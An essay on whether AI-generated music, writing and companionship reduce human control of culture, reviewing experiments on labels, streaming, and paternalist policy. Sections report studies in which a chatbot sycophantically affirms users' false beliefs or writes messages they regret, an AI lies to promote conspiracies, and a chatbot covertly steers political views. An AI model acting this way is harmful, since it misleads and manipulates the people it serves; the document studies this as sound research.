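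Adorno expected one result, observed another and said so, which is what Popper asked for. The result also undermines Adorno's 1938 argument that interviews were useless because listeners could answer only in the industry's terms. These viewers could answer in other terms when they were asked a different question.

The study doesn't refute the whole theory. By the 1960s Adorno had written that people see through the culture industry and want its products anyway, which describes a viewer who enjoys a wedding she knows is trivial. But if his theory fits both gullible and sceptical viewers, he would have to say what kind of viewer it doesn't fit. In "Free Time" he took the scepticism as a hopeful sign that people's real interests could still resist the media to some extent.

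The evidence is thin, because Adorno gave no proportions and the institute put off the full analysis for more urgent work. Asking people about political importance may also have prompted them to give answers that sounded sensible. Still, in "Transparencies on Film" he conceded that critics who look only at production are too sure that the industry's products match what consumers want. He thought researchers should give priority to studying the gap between a film's intended message and the one its audience takes from it.

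### The same songs in different worlds

The ideal test of whether promotion makes hits would be to rerun history with the same songs and a different chart. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts came close in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 people, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, visited an online "Music Lab" with 48 songs by unknown bands. They could listen to any song, rate it and download it.

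Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, which started at zero. Because the worlds began alike, any differences between their charts came from chance and from visitors following each other's choices.

The hits were bigger in the worlds with visible counts, and different songs became hits in different worlds. The song "Lockdown" came 26th among people who saw no counts, first in one world and 40th in another. But the songs that did best without counts rarely did badly in any world, and those that did worst rarely did well.

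In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the chart so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false ranking partly came true. But the very best songs eventually recovered, and visitors who saw the inverted chart downloaded fewer songs overall.

Adorno was therefore right that a song's success is weaker evidence of what people want than the industry claims, but wrong if he thought promotion could make almost any conventional song a hit. The experiments don't test his idea that people mistake recognition for liking, because visitors didn't hear the same song day after day for weeks.

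*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012), a reanalysis of the data by Coco Krumme and colleagues, found that the counts affected which songs people chose to hear, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. At least in this setting, the chart changed what people listened to but not what they liked. Whoever controls what people try first could therefore shape a whole musical culture without capturing anyone's preferences. This supports the influence claim, because it suggests that people could lose control of culture while their own judgement stayed sound.

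### Counting human authors

An advocate of the influence claim still has to say what would show that people haven't lost control. For culture, Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements, including the share of widely consumed content that comes mainly from humans, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are, and how the transmission of culture changes as AI spreads. They concede that there is often no outside reference point for judging how well a system serves people, and they list as an open question how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

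This last question raises a serious problem for any measure based on authorship. A couple might spend a week rejecting forty drafts of their wedding song from an AI system before accepting one. A songwriter might write whatever a recommendation algorithm rewards. The measure would count the couple's song toward AI's share of culture and the songwriter's toward the human share, although the couple had more say over their song than the songwriter did.

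Sahoo turns authorship into part of a formal index. His Cultural Human Influence Index is a weighted average of four scores, for production, selection, participation and diversity. The production score is

π_p = 1 − Σ α_d A_d,

where A_d is the share of people's attention that goes to AI-generated work in a field such as music, and α_d is the weight given to that field. If music and television count equally, and AI-made work takes 80% of listening and 50% of viewing, the score is 1 − (0.4 + 0.25) = 0.35.

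The formula defines AI authorship as a loss of human influence. The production score would fall even if people deliberately chose AI songs, directed how the systems made them and could change course whenever they liked. Under this definition, no observation could show that AI had taken over songwriting while people kept control of music. Sahoo sees part of this problem. He accepts that a community might legitimately choose AI culture and lower its score by doing so, and says that governments should respect the choice. But the index would still count the choice as a loss of influence, even though the community used its influence to make it.

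His selection score comes closer to measuring control. It is the share of decisions about distribution that a human could override, with the requirement that people actually do so at some minimum rate. But an editor at one large company would count as human influence whatever the public wanted, and a system that followed people's wishes well might miss the minimum rate because people would have little reason to override it.

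The participation score is the time people spend with each other divided by their total time with people and AI. A woman who spends three hours a day with friends and one with a chatbot scores 0.75. Her score falls to 0.5 if she spends two more hours with the chatbot and just as much time with her friends. It also falls to 0.5 if she cuts her time with friends to one hour and her chatbot time stays the same, though most people would worry about her much more in the second case.

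Sahoo measures the diversity of AI-made culture by dividing its entropy by that of human culture. Entropy here measures how evenly works are spread across languages, styles and values. If AI output scores 2 and human output scores 4, the ratio is 0.5. If human output then becomes less varied and also scores 2, the ratio rises to 1. Sahoo wants AI systems to meet a minimum diversity score, and notes that the citizens' assemblies would have to reset this minimum if human culture became less varied.

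These numbers could still be useful as warnings. A sudden fall in the human share of music is a good reason to investigate, but we can't tell from the numbers whether the influence claim is true.

### When people's wishes change

A better test would be whether culture changes when people's considered wishes change. Kulveit and colleagues suggest doing something similar for politics by tracking how effectively democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. They don't extend the idea to culture, though it could be applied there too.

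Suppose schools in one region start teaching the local language, and the share of people who want more songs in it rises from 20% to 50%. Over the next few years, the share of such songs among those that streaming services recommend there rises from 10% to 25%. In a similar region without the lessons, people's wishes stay the same and the share of songs rises from 10% to 13%. The extra change in the music is 15 − 3 = 12 percentage points, for a 30-point change in wishes, so

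responsiveness = 12 / 30 = 0.4.

The lessons matter because they change people's preferences from outside the streaming services. Researchers can't tell from a close match between the music and what people want whether a service followed its listeners or trained them. The order of events helps to distinguish the two, since a responsive service changes after its listeners do.

An advocate of the influence claim could now say in advance what would prove it wrong, without judging whether the songs are good. If AI's share of the music people hear rose from 20% to 90% over ten years and responsiveness stayed near 0.4, people would have kept their power to steer music, at least by this measure. If responsiveness fell to 0.1, they would have lost most of that power, even if they loved every song.

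Researchers would need to take the first measurements soon, because a low score in 2036 would mean little without an earlier one to compare it with. Human-made culture was never perfectly responsive. American radio in 1941, for example, offered little to listeners who wanted unusual music. Researchers would also have to choose whose preferences to track, since a culture might respond well to the majority but not to a minority, or respond to the public only when the companies that run it have no objection. Cases in which listeners and companies want different things would be the most revealing.

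The test measures whether people's wishes make a difference. Even a high score wouldn't satisfy someone who shares Pettit's concern about domination, because they would also want to know whether people could force the companies to make a change they had refused.

The test works least well in the case that worries Sahoo most, where people's wishes never change because the culture has fixed them. Researchers could try to change those wishes by offering randomly chosen people a year of music lessons, or a few months with an unfamiliar library, and then asking again what they want. If their wishes changed, researchers could observe how the services responded. If almost nobody's wishes changed, the result would fit both capture and ordinary contentment, so a critic who still claimed capture would need evidence from somewhere other than the listeners.

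## What enjoyment, approval and regret show about AI-made culture

Until somebody shows that AI-made culture has determined what people want, it makes sense to ask people what they think of it. Researchers have asked about poems, stories, pictures and songs, and the answers often depend on whether people think a human or an AI made the work.

### Ratings with and without a label

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery asked ChatGPT 3.5, which is now long out of date, for short poems in the styles of famous poets and kept the first ones it produced. Then 696 people rated ten poems on fourteen qualities. ChatGPT had written five of the poems, and the others were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. Porter and Machery told one group that AI had written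 all ten, another that human poets had, and a third nothing about who wrote them.

On a seven-point scale for overall quality, the AI poems averaged about 1.0 points higher than the human ones, and every AI poem scored higher than every human poem. But readers who believed AI had written the poems rated them about 0.8 points lower than readers who believed people had, whoever the real author was. If the two effects add up, an honestly labelled ChatGPT poem would still have scored higher than an honestly labelled human one, but only by about 0.2 points.

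Few of these readers were likely to know much about poetry. In a companion experiment, nine in ten participants read it a few times a year at most. Porter and Machery suggest that people liked the AI poems because they were easy to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, titled his reply *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). The AI poems clearly led on thirteen of the fourteen rated qualities, all but originality, which fits his complaint that they are banal. But readers can enjoy banal poems, so Davis's criticism doesn't show that these readers didn't enjoy them.

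Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested how authorship labels affect people's judgments of prose. The French writer Raymond Queneau told the same dull story about a bus passenger in ninety-nine styles. Haverals and Martin had GPT-4 rewrite the story in thirty of those styles and asked 556 people whether Queneau's version or the AI version suited each style better. People chose the AI version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% when the researchers secretly swapped the labels. Some of this effect may come from Queneau's name, since the label for the human version included it.

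Thirteen AI models did the same task and showed a stronger bias. They chose the AI version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. This is relevant to the influence claim because one fear is that AI systems will come to choose which works succeed and will favour work that suits machines. These models favoured the version labelled as human, a preference they probably learned from human writing and feedback. That preference does little to protect human authors if anyone can attach a false label.

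The effect of labels varies. A review, *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, reports that people tend to find paintings, music and choreography less beautiful when they think AI made them. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners' average liking was 3.15 for music labelled as a soundtrack, 2.87 for music labelled as AI and 2.89 for music with no label. Compared with no label, the soundtrack label raised liking, but the AI label made almost no difference. Listeners found the music about equally intense emotionally in all three cases. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of labels in short fiction, where the unlabelled stories scored lowest.

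### Favourites and their supposed makers

When a work has no label, people often form their own view of who made it. In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted fifty pictures, twenty-six of them AI-made, and asked readers which ones were made by humans. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of 9,152 people who also named a favourite. People thought their own favourite was human-made 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% when other people judged the same pictures. The gap was about as large for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones, and it appeared for all fifty pictures.

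Of the people who said they loathed AI art, 47% also picked an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those believed that a person had made it. Their dislike of AI art may still be more than snobbery. The blog's organiser had screened out AI pictures with obvious defects, so people may dislike most AI art for good reasons and still love one of the best examples. They may also have loved the picture partly because they thought a person had made it.

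Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people enjoyed a picture more because they thought a human made it, or thought a human made it because they enjoyed it. In Porter and Machery's experiment, the readers who knew nothing about the authors rated each poem before guessing who wrote it, and the same pattern appeared. For each extra point they gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a human had written it. Some may have had a hunch about the author while they were still reading, so this order doesn't rule out that the hunch affected the rating.

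Similarly, in a small music study, *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 32 of the 34 people who preferred an AI-generated calm track to a human one thought a human had composed the one they preferred. If such beliefs affect enjoyment, a rating of unlabelled music may reflect both the sound and a false belief about where it came from.

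### Trained readers and everyone else

Adorno trusted his own trained ear, but his opponents suspected that his training had taught him only the preferences of his class. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tests trained taste more fairly. Writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and several AI models produced passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of fifty prize-winning or emerging authors. Then 28 readers with the same training as the writers and 516 other college-educated readers compared unlabelled pairs of passages.

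When the AI models worked from written instructions alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, but the other readers thought the AI passages were better written. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on one author's complete works, and both groups preferred the AI writing. The researchers estimated that the trained readers would pick the AI passage for quality about 58% of the time and the other readers about 70%.

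The earlier passages had no label, so the trained readers couldn't have been marking them down because of one. They objected to the prose, including its clichés, and many changed their verdict when the prose changed. They also agreed with one another about quality much more than the other readers did. For the first set of passages, they scored 0.41 and the other readers scored 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This suggests they were noticing the same things, though people who attended similar courses might also share the same prejudices.

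These readers come fairly close to the panel of competent judges that Mill wanted, except that they judged quality instead of pleasure. Their verdict supports neither critics who say AI writing must be empty nor defenders who say critics only dislike machines. It also doesn't undermine the other readers' enjoyment of the clichéd passages. A trained reader might persuade one of them that a passage is full of stock phrases, but that person could still like the phrases.

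### Which rating shows what someone wants

Suppose a man loves a song about a brother's death, then learns that AI wrote it and likes it much less. A music company could say his first reaction was honest and his second was prejudiced. A critic of AI could say the company had tricked him the first time.

Which of them is right depends on why he changed his mind. He may have valued the song as one person's account of grief, in which case the label corrected a mistake about something he cares about. Or he may assume that machines write clumsy tunes, and now hear clumsiness that isn't there. Haverals and Martin found signs of the second kind of change, because their judges praised a feature under one label and faulted it under the other. Someone who calls a repetition playful when told Queneau wrote it, and mechanical when told GPT-4 did, may be responding to the label more than to the sentence.

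The blind rating is therefore better evidence of how much he enjoys the tune and words when nothing reminds him of their origin, while the labelled rating is better evidence of whether he wants such songs in his life, because he will usually want to know what he is choosing. A reflective preference requires informed thought. When he listens blind, he lacks information that many people consider important, but if he rates a song ten seconds after reading its label, he may not have thought much about it.

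Chen and colleagues cite research in which people rated an image, learned that AI had made it, and then lowered their rating. Researchers could show participants both ratings some weeks later and ask which one they stand by, so that nobody else would have to decide which reaction was authentic. Some would probably feel embarrassed at having changed their minds, while others would say that of course it matters who made the image.

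The label experiments give some support to Adorno's claim that listeners credit a song with pleasure that comes from somewhere else. People do seem to credit works with pleasure that comes partly from their beliefs about the maker. But this is also true of people who admire Queneau or Beethoven, so it gives no special reason to distrust people who enjoy AI songs. And if someone rates a song lower after reading its label, that doesn't show that the song harmed them.

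### Listening longer than one wants to

Streaming companies know much more about how long people listen than about how much they value what they hear. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why this can mislead even a company that wants its users to be happy. They compare the company to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without thinking, and the host refills it, though she hoped he would move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, she might have been glad of more, and the host can't tell the two cases apart by watching how much she eats.

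In this model, a person has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. If a song appeals to her impulsive side, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, she uses her thoughtful side to decide whether to continue. She also uses it to decide whether to open the app in the first place, knowing roughly how the session will go.

Let *v* be the average value of a song to her thoughtful side while she still wants music, and *W* the value of what she could be doing instead. After each song there is a probability *q* that she still wants more, and a probability *p* that impulse carries her on regardless. Once she has had enough, further songs are worth nothing to her, but each still costs her *W* in lost time. On average,

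songs heard = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

In both formulas, the part with *q* covers the songs she wanted and the part with *p* covers those she didn't. If the net value would be negative, she stays away. The table uses *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| The service | *q* | *p* | Songs heard | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good songs with no pull on impulse | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
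| Equally good songs with a strong pull | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Songs that hold her interest longer, with no pull | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| The original songs with a very strong pull | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

She hears nine songs in each of the middle rows, but gets nine times as much out of them in one as in the other. If the company keeps the quality fixed and increases the pull to make her listen as long as possible, she reaches ten songs at *p* = 5/6, where her net value is zero. A slightly stronger pull makes her quit, so the company would see her listening rise steadily until she deleted the app.

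A strong pull isn't always bad, because catchy songs are often better songs. Suppose that *v* rises with the pull, so that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*. She then does best when *p* = 0.5, where she hears six songs and gets a net value of six, compared with five when there was no pull. If the pull is any stronger, she listens longer but gets less net value.

This lets a critic say that someone listens too much without saying that her songs are bad or that the company means her harm. But Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that the thoughtful side's preferences are the person's actual ones. Sugden would object to this assumption for the same reason that he objects to looking for Joe's true preference between cake and fruit. A woman who planned to stop at five songs and listened to nine might think the next morning that her plan was too strict.

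The model also shows only what could happen. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media for a while seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. We would need similar evidence about AI songs. Researchers could turn off autoplay for some listeners, or ask people the next day how many of the previous night's songs they were glad to have heard.

### What people approve of in a chatbot

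Chatbot companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations from users, a more direct signal than listening time. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, compared these ratings with signs that a conversation might disempower the user. The chatbot was Claude, made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. Douglas and Duvenaud had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

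They look for three kinds of distortion, which they illustrate with a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

- In reality distortion, her beliefs become less accurate. The chatbot might convince her that the forest is only degraded scrubland.
- In value judgment distortion, her judgments stop reflecting her own values. She might come to rank economic needs above wildlife under the chatbot's influence.
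- In action distortion, what she does conflicts with her values. She might let the chatbot write her public comment, which then misstates her view.

A single conversation rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, such as a user handing her moral judgments to the chatbot, instead of distortion itself. They had another Claude model classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It found a severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of them, and a severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion in even fewer. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential for reality distortion.

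Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Users had usually asked for what they got. For example, they asked whether they were in the wrong, and the chatbot told them that their partner was a narcissist. Or they asked what to text someone, and it gave them the exact words and told them how many hours to wait before sending. When the chatbot distorted a user's picture of reality, it mostly did so by agreeing enthusiastically with what the user already suspected.

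The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for it than to the average conversation.

They also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. When users had adopted false beliefs, the approval rate was still above average. Most of these users went on believing, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. When users had acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its value judgments in ways that didn't fit their own values, approval was well below average. Some had sent a message the chatbot had written for them and regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

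### How much the ratings prove

The low ratings for regretted messages are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers often recognised these cases because the user had expressed regret, and a user who regrets a message is likely to give a thumbs-down. If a man sent an apology that Claude had written and it saved his marriage, he would probably not appear among these cases. The finding that users with false beliefs still approved of the conversations that misled them is more informative, because the researchers could recognise a false belief without the user being unhappy about it.

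All the ratings have other limits. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked. We also don't know how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. A user who asks for a text message and gets a good one has a reason to be pleased, even if she should have written it herself.

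Someone also has to decide which values are authentically a user's. *Who's in Charge?* used a language model to assess, from one transcript, whether a conversation put those values at risk. The model came within one severity level of human labellers more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and the labellers couldn't see the users' values either. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't in itself disempowering, and that users' high ratings may reflect a lasting human desire to defer. If a woman knowingly lets a chatbot settle her quarrels with her sister, a researcher who says this goes against her real values needs evidence from her.

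Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* by assigning people to conversations at random. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that either argued against the theory or argued for it and was free to lie. People who heard it argue for the theory found it more informative and more collaborative, and afterwards they trusted AI more. Because assignment was random, the difference can't come from the kind of person who seeks out such conversations. A later correction reversed the effect on people's beliefs.

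So people's approval of a conversation is poor evidence that it was truthful. This applies less directly to culture, because a ballad usually makes no factual claim, unlike a chatbot that falsely tells someone the neighbours are spying on them. If a listener gives a song a thumbs-up because she enjoyed it, she is the best judge of that. But the chatbot studies also show that people can approve of something at the time and miss a harm. This would matter for songs if listening to them caused harm that appeared later, which nobody has shown.

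Approval may also shape how chatbots behave in future, because companies train them partly with a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will like. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to pick among them. The share of disempowering replies hardly changed, so this particular model did little to increase or reduce Claude's tendency to take over people's decisions.

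### What regret adds

Regret seems to deserve more weight than approval, because a person who feels it is disagreeing with herself. Frankfurt's test relies on this kind of sign, a wish that some desire hadn't moved her. Regret also answers the elitism charge, since the standard is her own and not a critic's.

But people often regret how things turned out rather than how they decided. Many of the users who regretted sending Claude's messages did so after a quarrel, a rejection or being blocked, and they might have regretted their own words just as much. Some people also never discover that they have something to regret, like the users who kept believing their conspiracy theories. A lack of regret is therefore much better evidence when the person has had time and some way to find out whether anything went wrong.

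With songs, it also matters what the regret is about. A fan who learns that her favourite singer doesn't exist may regret spending her evenings on AI music, or she may only be sorry that somebody lied to her. Researchers could separate the two by comparing fans like her with fans who knew from the start. If those who knew were still happy a year later with how they had spent their evenings, the lie was probably the problem. If they also wished they had spent the time differently, the critic would have a case that didn't depend on his own taste.

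### Persuasion that people don't notice

Sahoo's idea of a self-concealing loss is worrying because a person can't regret an influence she never discovers. A large experiment has tested one version of this idea. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks, they secretly set it to spend the next eight weeks arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

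At the end, some of the users with an ordinary chatbot had a single conversation in which it argued openly against their view. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is statistically hard to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader scale of attitudes, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36.

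The covert chatbot persuaded people less than the open one partly because it rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and it never mentioned the subject to 40% of the users it was meant to persuade, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. But even among people who got a covert argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open chatbot's effect. This is probably because a passing remark in a chat about household bills is a weak argument.

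The comparison somewhat favours open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately after the conversation, and such effects can fade. In a side experiment, they paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. The users' attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations at first, but the shift had shrunk to 0.101 three weeks later.

Users who received the covert persuasion were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. They used it just as much during the study, but the researchers were paying them to use it. This is modest evidence that people can sometimes sense when something is steering them.

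These results should reduce the fear that a company could quietly change a population's opinions by adding a few hints to its chatbot. They don't rule out smaller dangers, and Velez and colleagues point out that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. The researchers also kept their chatbot restrained, didn't train the model to be more persuasive, and told participants that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A more aggressive company might persuade more people, though its users would be more likely to notice.

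In tests of open persuasion, however, AI changed people's minds more than world championship debaters did, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence of comparable effects outside such studies, perhaps because few people choose to sit through an argument with an AI. In the experiment on basic income, though, the people whose views moved by 21 points could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Noticing the influence didn't protect them from it, just as seeing through the culture industry didn't protect the listeners in Adorno's later essays.

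The experiment leaves out some of the likeliest ways AI could influence culture. The chatbot could bring up basic income only in conversations about money, but a music service deals with music every time someone opens it. It can also influence which songs people try without arguing or giving them a new belief, as the download counts did in the Music Lab.

The experiment would also miss any change that affected everyone. The researchers compared users of one chatbot with users of another, and both groups lived in the same country, heard the same songs and watched the same television. If AI-made culture were slowly changing what all of them wanted, both groups would change in the same way and the comparison would show no difference.

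## Who should decide, and how far to override people's choices

Governments and companies are already deciding what to do about AI-made culture, and they can't wait for a nationwide experiment. Some remedies need little evidence because they leave people's choices alone. Taking away something a listener is happy with requires much more evidence, and the decision must be made by someone who has the right to make it.

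### From labels to bans

Labeling AI-made songs overrides people's choices the least. It isn't paternalist on Gerald Dworkin's definition, because it doesn't interfere with listeners, who judge for themselves what to do with the information. But somebody still has to decide what the label covers. If a couple who rejected forty drafts of their wedding song get the same label as a spammer who uploads a thousand tracks a day, listeners won't learn much from it.

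User controls go slightly further, because they change what the listener hears, but only at her request. She might filter out AI music or set the app to stop after five songs. If the app then stops while she wants to go on, this isn't paternalistic, because she agreed to the limit. A default, by contrast, relies on the company's judgment of what listeners want or should want, as when Deezer excludes AI tracks from its recommendations. A switch to bring the tracks back would let listeners decide for themselves.

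Support for human creators costs other people money. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing revenue from AI and spending some of it on human participation in important sectors. Sahoo would make AI companies in creative fields share licensing revenue, so that people can still earn a living there. Both plans leave AI songs available, perhaps at a higher price. A legislator who supports them to protect musicians' incomes isn't being paternalist, but it would be paternalist to support them in the hope that higher prices will lead people to return to Schubert, if the public hasn't asked for this. Whatever the motive, officials have to judge which creators should get the money.

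Rules for designing AI companions, chatbots people use as friends or partners, restrict what companies may sell. Sahoo would require companies to disclose that a companion is artificial, and would forbid deceptive signs of intimacy and designs that exploit loneliness to keep people talking. Companies would also have to refer users to a human in a crisis or after prolonged dependency, and show that their product wasn't systematically displacing the friends and relatives people rely on.

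The rule against deception lets the user judge for herself, knowing what she is talking to. But the rule about dependency relies on someone else's view of how much she should depend on a chatbot. In an essay on Mill's objections to paternalism, Gerald Dworkin calls this kind of paternalism "impure", because the government restricts one group, such as cigarette makers, to protect another, such as smokers. The user may still feel restricted herself if the chatbot keeps urging her to phone her sister. She would have less to complain about if she could turn the reminders off.

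Bans override people's choices the most, and they rely on the judgment of whoever passes them. But a ban isn't always paternalist, since a country that outlaws AI copies of singers' voices may only be protecting the singers.

### When users want everyone to stop

A ban can also give people something they want and can't get on their own. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill imagined factory workers who would all be better off working nine hours a day than ten. A worker who left an hour early alone would lose his job or a tenth of his wages. Mill thought a law might be needed "to give effect to" the workers' judgment of their own interests, not to overrule it.

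Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for a similar problem among American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. Then they asked the same question but told students to assume that all participating students at their university had also been asked to deactivate for money. Finally, they asked each student to choose for all the participants, including herself. She could ask to be paid if everyone had to deactivate, or give up money to have everyone deactivate.

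The students had a reason to answer honestly. A computer would draw an offer, and a student selected for the study would receive that amount if it was more than she had said she needed. If she asked for too much, she could therefore miss a deal she wanted.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they needed if the other participants had been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
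| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Economists would normally take the first row as proof that the apps benefit their users. But it compares using an app with being one of the few people who don't use it. Let *u*(1, *X*) be what a student gets from a free app when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) what she gets from staying off it. Set her benefit at zero if nobody uses it. She is in a trap when

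*u*(0, *X*) < *u*(1, *X*) < 0.

She uses the app because staying off would be worse, but she would be better off if it didn't exist. The payment for leaving alone measures *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*), and the payment for everyone to leave measures *u*(1, *X*). For TikTok, the averages imply that

*u*(0, *X*) = −24 − 55 = −79.

So being off TikTok for four weeks while other people were on it cost the average user about $79. This figure is rough, partly because only students at the same university would have left TikTok. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wanted to live without the app why they still used it, the most common reason they gave was fear of missing out.

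Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps to check whether the students' answers merely reflected a dislike of technology companies or of other people staring at their phones. Users valued these apps less when everyone had to give them up, but still wanted a substantial payment to do so.

The students who took part may not be typical. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to participate, and people who love an app are probably less willing to risk losing it. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The researchers would carry out the collective version only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students. Instagram participants put the chance of this at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely were keener for everyone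 to leave.

This justification doesn't rank tastes, because the users themselves say they would be better off. It also isn't paternalist towards a student who would pay for the ban, because she consents to it. But 40% of the TikTok users wouldn't pay, and a ban would override them for other people's benefit. On Instagram, the average user would pay $6 for everyone to leave, yet most users wouldn't pay anything. A vote among them might therefore keep the app, even though the sum of their valuations favours closing it.

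Mill's harm principle doesn't clearly support a ban either. People can feel left out when their neighbours hold a party, but nobody thinks that is a reason to forbid parties. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked hypothetical questions, many people also said they would prefer a world without luxury goods. If every trap justified a ban, governments would have to ban luxury goods too. A pledge wouldn't override anyone's choice, because students could promise to leave only if two-thirds of their college did the same, and anyone who liked the app could refuse to sign.

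Nobody has run this experiment on AI-made culture. Someone who listens to AI ballads through headphones probably harms her neighbours no more than someone who uses a map. A trap is easier to imagine with AI companions. If a woman's friends start spending their evenings with chatbots, she may start using one too because nobody is free to see her, even though she would prefer that none of them used chatbots. Researchers could test this by asking users of these apps the same questions.

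### Subsidising a wide range of options

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who analysed paternalism) gave a reason to support culture that doesn't depend on what current audiences want. In "Can a Liberal State Support Art?" (1985), he rejects two familiar approaches. One, which he calls "lofty", funds art for its excellence, whether or not people want it. The other, the economic approach, funds what people would be willing to pay for.

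MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reading/Discussion Questions for September 24* asks students why opera and fiction don't qualify for support as public goods, like clean air. Dworkin's difficulty with treating the arts as public goods is that people know they want clean air before they get it, and their grandchildren will want it too, but what their grandchildren will want from music depends on the music they grow up with. We can't use future people's preferences to choose a culture when the culture will help form those preferences.

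Dworkin distinguishes the particular works in a culture from its structure, meaning the forms and traditions that make those works possible. His main example is language. A person whose language has lost the words for an idea may not miss them, but she has fewer thoughts open to her. Dworkin thinks that people are better off with a richer structure, which offers more distinct possibilities, and that each generation should look after it as a trustee for the next. In his view, the state shouldn't try to promote particular works.

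On this view, an official could fund a conservatoire without thinking that Schubert is better than AI ballads, because very few people can revive a way of playing once its last teachers have died, while anyone can generate another ballad. Listeners can still play whatever they like. Taxpayers have to contribute, and some may resent it, but the policy isn't paternalist because the money is spent for the sake of later generations.

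The official does have to decide what counts as a distinct possibility. Adorno and swing fans would have disagreed about whether swing was distinct from sweet music. AI generators could produce ballads in a thousand languages, and someone would have to judge whether this made the culture a thousand times richer or hardly richer at all. Joseph Raz, another liberal philosopher, held that governments should provide an adequate range of options. One objection, made in a post from King's College London, is that people in a pluralist society will never agree on what the range should include.

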